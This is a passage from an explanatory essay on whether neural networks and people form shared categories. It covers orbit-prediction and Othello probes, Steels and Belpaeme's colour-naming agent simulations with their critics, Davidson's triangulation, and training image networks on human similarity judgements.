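The strange formulas are weak evidence about how the network works, because a search program has to return something and may return nonsense if the predictions are inaccurate. Researchers can use the probe to reject only the account they thought to test, as Vafa and colleagues acknowledge. The network could have organised the orbits in another consistent way, perhaps one closer to Kepler's.

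Experiments with the board game Othello suggest what such networks learn instead. The game's rules allow only certain moves from each position. Vafa and colleagues took networks that had learned to predict moves, nearly always legal ones, and trained them to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed boards were often wrong but allowed the same next moves as the real ones. The networks had kept the distinctions they needed to predict the next move and blurred some of the others. In the simulated solar systems, the planets didn't affect one another, so a network could predict their positions from the shapes of the orbits without calculating a force.

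None of this shows that a person would have done better with the same input. Kepler studied planetary positions for years without finding Newton's law, and Newton also had evidence from falling objects and the Moon. Even a model that has read about the law may not apply it. Vafa and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a planet's positions and a few values of the force, without saying that the values were forces, and asked for the missing values. The models had surely read about gravity many times, but most of their predictions were poor, and the search program didn't recover Newton's law from them.

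*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) looks for the cause of the transformer's failure in its inductive biases, since 20 billion pieces of training data hadn't been enough. An earlier result supports that approach. As Vafa and colleagues note, Pablo Lemos and colleagues recovered the law of gravity from orbital data in 2023 with a different kind of network. Lemos's team had built Newton's laws of motion into its design, so it already had the link between force and acceleration and only had to learn how the force depended on mass and distance.

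## Can communication make categories shared when experience does not?

Quine pointed out that other people correct a child's use of words, though nobody builds categories into the child as Lemos's team built physics into their network. Through such correction, learners that talk to one another might develop shared categories that their separate experience would not have given them.

Steels and Belpaeme (2005), in *Coordinating perceptually grounded categories through language*, tested this idea with simulated robots, or agents. They wanted to design machines that could agree about colours without a ready-made list of categories. The agents' input came from measurements of the light that 1,269 real colour chips reflect. Every agent used the same standard model of human colour vision, which turned each measurement into three numbers for lightness, redness against greenness, and yellowness against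 blueness.

### Ten agents learning alone

The agents first learned by themselves, starting with no categories. They played what Steels and Belpaeme call a discrimination game, which trains an agent to tell one colour from others:

1. The agent receives four randomly chosen chips and learns which of them is the topic.
2. It puts each chip in whichever of its categories responds most strongly. A category is a small network whose units each respond most to one colour and less to colours farther away.
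3. The agent succeeds if no other chip is in the same category as the topic.
4. After a success, it strengthens that category. After a failure, it usually creates a new category centred on the topic. If its success rate is already 95 per cent or more, it extends an existing category instead.

Unused categories gradually fade. After 1,000 games, the ten agents were succeeding almost every time, but they had divided up the colours differently.

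Steels and Belpaeme measured the differences with a score called category variance. For two agents, they took the distance from each category to the other agent's nearest category, added up these distances in both directions, and divided the total by the product of the two agents' numbers of categories. A population's category variance is the average over all pairs of agents, and it is zero if they all have identical categories.

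For a simplified example, suppose each category is a point on a single scale of lightness. One agent has categories at 10 and 50, and another has them at 20 and 60. Each category is 10 away from its nearest counterpart, so the score is (10 + 10 + 10 + 10)/(2 × 2), or 10. If each agent had four categories, all still 10 away from their nearest counterparts, the score would be 80/16, or 5. More categories produce a lower score even if the mismatches are just as large. Steels and Belpaeme warn that the scores are meaningful only in comparison with one another.

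They repeated the experiment with five populations that differed only in their random seeds. The variance was between 9 and 10 within a population and between 10 and 11.3 across populations. These agents never interacted, so belonging to the same population could hardly have made them more alike. The agents also played different random games, so some of the disagreement came from different input. But the task itself also allowed a lot of disagreement, because the chips in a game were always well separated in colour and many different sets of boundaries would tell them apart.

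### Inheriting categories

Steels and Belpaeme also tried agents born with "colour genes" that fixed their categories for life. In each generation, the half that did best at the discrimination game survived, and each survivor produced one copy with a random change. Successful genes soon spread through the population, and the variance within it fell to 0.40 or less.

Between populations, however, the variance was about 4 to 6. Several sets of categories worked well, and chance determined which one took over in each population. Evolving agents also adapted slowly when the researchers added new colours, taking about 20 generations, whereas learning agents took a couple of dozen games.

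The simulation complicates the suggestion that natural selection gave people similar ways of grouping things because those ways worked. Selection led related robots to share categories, but those categories were only one of many workable sets, and a robot with a different ancestry, or none, could do equally well with another.

### Naming colours for one another

In the third experiment, the agents learned categories and words together by playing a guessing game:

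1. A speaker and a hearer see the same four chips. Only the speaker knows which one is the topic.
2. The speaker finds a category that separates the topic from the other chips and says the word it most strongly associates with that category. If it has no word, it makes one up from random syllables.
3. The hearer finds the category it associates with the word and points to the chip that fits best.
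4. If the hearer points to the wrong chip or doesn't know the word, the speaker points to the topic. The hearer then adjusts its categories and vocabulary to fit.

Each link between a word and a category has a strength from 0 to 1, starting at 0.5. After a successful game, both agents add 0.1 to the link they used and subtract 0.1 from its competitors. After a failure, they subtract 0.1 from the link they used. A word that a few agents understand succeeds more often, so they use it more, and other agents pick it up. Success also strengthens the category linked to the word, which makes that category more likely to survive.

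After 10,000 games, the agents understood one another about 90 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. Many of the failures involved colours near a boundary, where two agents could reasonably use different words. The table compares the agents' categories with those from the other experiments.

| How the agents got their categories | Variance within a population | Variance between populations |
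|---|---|---|
| Learning alone | 9.22 to 9.83 | 10.14 to 11.25 |
| Evolution | 0.05 to 0.40 | 3.67 to 6.26 |
| Learning while naming colours | 0.30 to 0.55 | 3.83 to 6.08 |

Communication made agents in the same population almost as alike as inheritance did. The lower variance between populations is harder to interpret. Populations that never met could not have coordinated with each other, and a larger number of categories would also lower the variance. Ratios avoid most of this problem. Among agents that learned with language, those from different populations differed about 12 times as much as those from the same population, compared with only about 1.1 times for agents that learned alone.

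No agent could inspect another's categories, but words and pointing gave each agent evidence about how the others divided up the colours. This evidence added to their input and made their categories converge. These agents invented their own colour words, whereas people supplied the labels that Laakso and Cottrell's networks shared. Steels and Belpaeme argue that agents who formed their categories before learning words would have diverged too far to communicate well.

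The categories could also outlast the agents that invented them. In a population of five, the researchers regularly replaced one agent with a newcomer that had no categories or words. Communication held up with a replacement every 200 games, but not with one every 20.

### Agreeing with each other but not with people

Unlike the random chips, real scenes have a natural pattern for the agents to find, because some colours are much more common than others. Many researchers think that this pattern is enough to give everyone the same categories. Steels and Belpaeme therefore took 25,000 pixels from photographs of plants, animals and landscapes, and 25,000 from photographs of towns. They used a clustering program, which groups nearby colours together, to form 11 categories for each agent. Agents with either set of real colours still differed from one another, but only about half as much as agents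 with random colours.

It did even less to make them agree with people. Categories from natural scenes correlated with human colour categories at 0.62, those from towns at 0.58, and those from random colours at 0.56. Communication between agents doesn't make their categories match people's either. Belpaeme's *Reaching coherent color categories through communication* describes an earlier simulation in which ten agents developed similar categories by talking. Most had one category for light, warm colours and another for dark, cool ones, but their categories did not otherwise resemble human ones. Engineers who want a robot to share people's categories will probably need to have it communicate with people.

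### Objections to the colour experiments

In *Sharing perceptually grounded categories in uniform and nonuniform populations*, Jameson criticised giving every agent the same model of vision. The model determines which mixtures of light look the same, so it gives the agents part of the human way of grouping colours before they learn anything. A model of honeybee vision would have led to very different categories. Using a single model also leaves out the variation among people, some of whom are colour-blind but still manage to use colour words with everyone else.

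Steels and Belpaeme replied with an experiment by their student Joris Bleys, who gave each agent slightly different colour perception by randomly varying all three numbers. These mixed populations learned to communicate as well as uniform ones, even though their categories differed more, with a variance of 6.45 compared with 3.18. Quine had said that people also use words equally successfully despite such internal differences.

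But Bleys's variations were mild. Moving every colour slightly in the same direction leaves the distances between colours unchanged, whereas colour blindness removes some distinctions altogether. Steels and Belpaeme acknowledge that agents with such a basic incompatibility could communicate only by using something other than colour, as Quine's colour-blind man does.

Harnad (2005) objected more broadly, in *Language and the game of life*, that the guessing game is a poor model of both categories and language. An agent can tell a mushroom from the three beside it just by comparing them, but to categorise it, the agent has to decide what kind of thing it is when nothing else is there. Animals learn to do this from the consequences of mistakes such as eating a poisonous mushroom. Colours are also unusual because they vary in only a few ways and people are born with much of the equipment for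 sorting them.

Harnad thinks language evolved because it lets people learn categories from descriptions. Someone who knows what horses and stripes are can learn what a zebra is without having seen one. The agents can't do this, because they have no way to combine words. Harnad says pointing would be enough if they only need to indicate one of four visible chips.

Steels and Belpaeme answered that they were not trying to explain all of language. A person who tells a companion not to eat the yellow mushrooms is playing a guessing game, and words also work when the two can't see the same things or when a gesture is unclear. They also replied that categorising always depends on context, since calling a mushroom yellow doesn't help if every mushroom in the wood is yellow.

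Their reply justifies the guessing game as a model of one use of language, but it doesn't answer Harnad's point about descriptions, which matters for any comparison between people and machines. Two learners can get the same category from a description without either having experienced an example, but not from naming chips.

Another difficulty is that the simulated agents' colour categories became almost identical, while those of real speakers vary considerably. Michael Webster and Paul Kay pointed out that even among people who speak the same language, one person's best example of green may be close to another's best example of blue or yellow. Steels and Belpaeme had found similar variation when they asked people to play guessing games. They suggested that people who often talk to each other, such as a family or a team of designers, align their categories more closely, but there was almost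 no evidence about this at the time.

### Naming games with robots and language models

Physical robots have less tidy input than the colour agents. In Steels's earlier Talking Heads experiment, agents viewed a scene through cameras and could describe an object by its position, size, shape or colour. One agent might use the invented word "babodo" for the object farthest to the right, while another used it for bluish green. Their games succeeded as long as the rightmost object was bluish green, so more games of that kind would never have revealed the difference in meaning. It appeared only when the rightmost object was another colour.

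These games also require the agents to find out whether they understood each other. Paul Vogt and Andrew Smith doubted that children need such feedback, and later work shows that agents can do without it. In 2023 Tadahiro Taniguchi and colleagues described a naming game for neural networks in which two agents attend to the same object and the hearer decides whether to accept the name the speaker proposes. The hearer calculates how probable its own perception of the object would be under the new name and under its current one. If the new name makes the perception at least as probable, the hearer accepts it. Otherwise it accepts with a probability equal to the new value divided by the current one. For example, if the perception has a probability of 0.3 under the new name and 0.4 under the current one, the chance of acceptance is 75 per cent.

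Taniguchi and colleagues showed that, in theory, repeating this exchange is equivalent to a standard method of statistical inference. The shared names come to reflect what both agents have perceived, although neither can access the other's perceptions. The agents still have to attend to the same object, which is difficult for robots in a cluttered room.

Large language models can settle on shared names too. In 2025 Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli paired models repeatedly and rewarded them for choosing the same name from a list. Whole groups came to use one name without any model seeing the group's choices. But the models had no objects to sort, so the experiment could not test whether agreeing on a name brings categories closer together.

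### Triangulation

From the 1980s, Davidson argued that interaction not only makes categories similar but also helps determine what a creature's thoughts are about. Suppose a dog has learned to salivate when a bell rings. The causes of its response include the bell, the vibrating air and the activity in its ears. People say that the dog is responding to the bell, but nothing about the dog alone seems to make that more correct than saying it is responding to the activity in its ears.

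Suppose that a second creature hears the bell and also notices how the first one reacts. Each creature's response has a chain of causes that runs back through its ears and the air, and the two chains meet at the bell. Davidson concluded that the bell is what both creatures are responding to, because it is the cause they share. He called this triangulation, after the method of locating an object by taking its direction from two places.

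Triangulation also makes it possible to be mistaken. If two creatures usually react alike and one day they don't, one of them may be wrong. Davidson thought that a creature that had never interacted with another could not have the idea of being right or wrong about a shared world, and so could not have thoughts. He thought that having beliefs also requires communicating in language. Triangulation alone was not enough, in his view, since animals without language also react to one another and to common objects.

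Critics object that two chains of causes can meet in more than one place. Two people looking at a tile both respond to the tile, its upper surface and the lamp that lights it. To pick out the tile as the relevant cause, we need to know what they treat as the same thing from one occasion to the next, which is part of what triangulation was supposed to explain. The word "babodo" shows a related problem. Both agents were looking at the same object, but that didn't settle whether the word referred to its position or its colour.

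Davidson could reply that further conversation narrows the possibilities, as further games did for "babodo", and that he never expected to explain thought through something simpler. This is reasonable, but conversation can remove only the differences that come up. A robot and a person who talk about tiles every day may still disagree about a case neither has mentioned. If Davidson is right, though, no amount of matching input could replace interaction. A robot that had received a perfect recording of a person's experience, but had never responded to anyone, would have no thoughts to compare with the person's.

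### Training networks on human judgements

Researchers can also align a network with people by training it directly on people's judgements of similarity. In the earlier odd-one-out example, a person and another learner disagreed because they gave different weights to "food" and "red". Doubling the learner's food values and halving its red values changes its (1, 2) for a tomato into the person's (2, 1), and makes its values for the other two objects match too. The same adjustment corrects its choices about any other objects for which it weighs food and redness wrongly in the same way, including objects nobody has judged.

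Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues reported in 2023 that adjusting image networks to fit human choices could improve their broad arrangement of objects but damage the finer distinctions. The human data mostly compared very different things, such as a tomato and a table, so they contained little information about how to tell similar things apart. When the team also required the networks to preserve the relations between neighbouring pictures, the networks became better at learning new categories from a few examples.

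In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (2025), Muttenthaler and another team extended the method in three stages:

1. They adjusted a large image network, the teacher, to reproduce people's odd-one-out choices.
2. The teacher then judged many new sets of three pictures, which gave the team far more data than people could have supplied.
3. They trained other image networks to give the same judgements as the teacher.

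Afterwards, these networks matched people's choices better on several tests, and were more often uncertain in the cases where people were uncertain. One test used new human judgements that ranged from broad comparisons between kinds of things to fine comparisons within one category. The networks also became better at learning from few examples and at recognising objects in pictures unlike their training pictures.

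The networks had not just memorised people's answers, since they improved on new pictures and on tasks other than judging similarity. Their agreement with people therefore extended to new cases, at least among photographs. The gains in recognition are particularly useful evidence because nobody had trained the networks to copy human answers on that task. But the students also learned from a powerful teacher network, which might have helped them even without the human judgements. To separate the two influences, researchers need to compare these students with others that learned from the same teacher before it was adjusted.

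It is harder to establish whether the networks now share people's internal structure. The training changes the distances between representations to fit human judgements, so a higher similarity score is partly what the researchers trained for. The network that relied on a single pixel also showed that very different features can produce similar distances. Suppose a network's "food" values depend on whether there is a plate in the picture. Adjusting the weight of those values would improve the network's choices about photographs of meals, but the network would still group a toy fire engine on a plate with the tomato.
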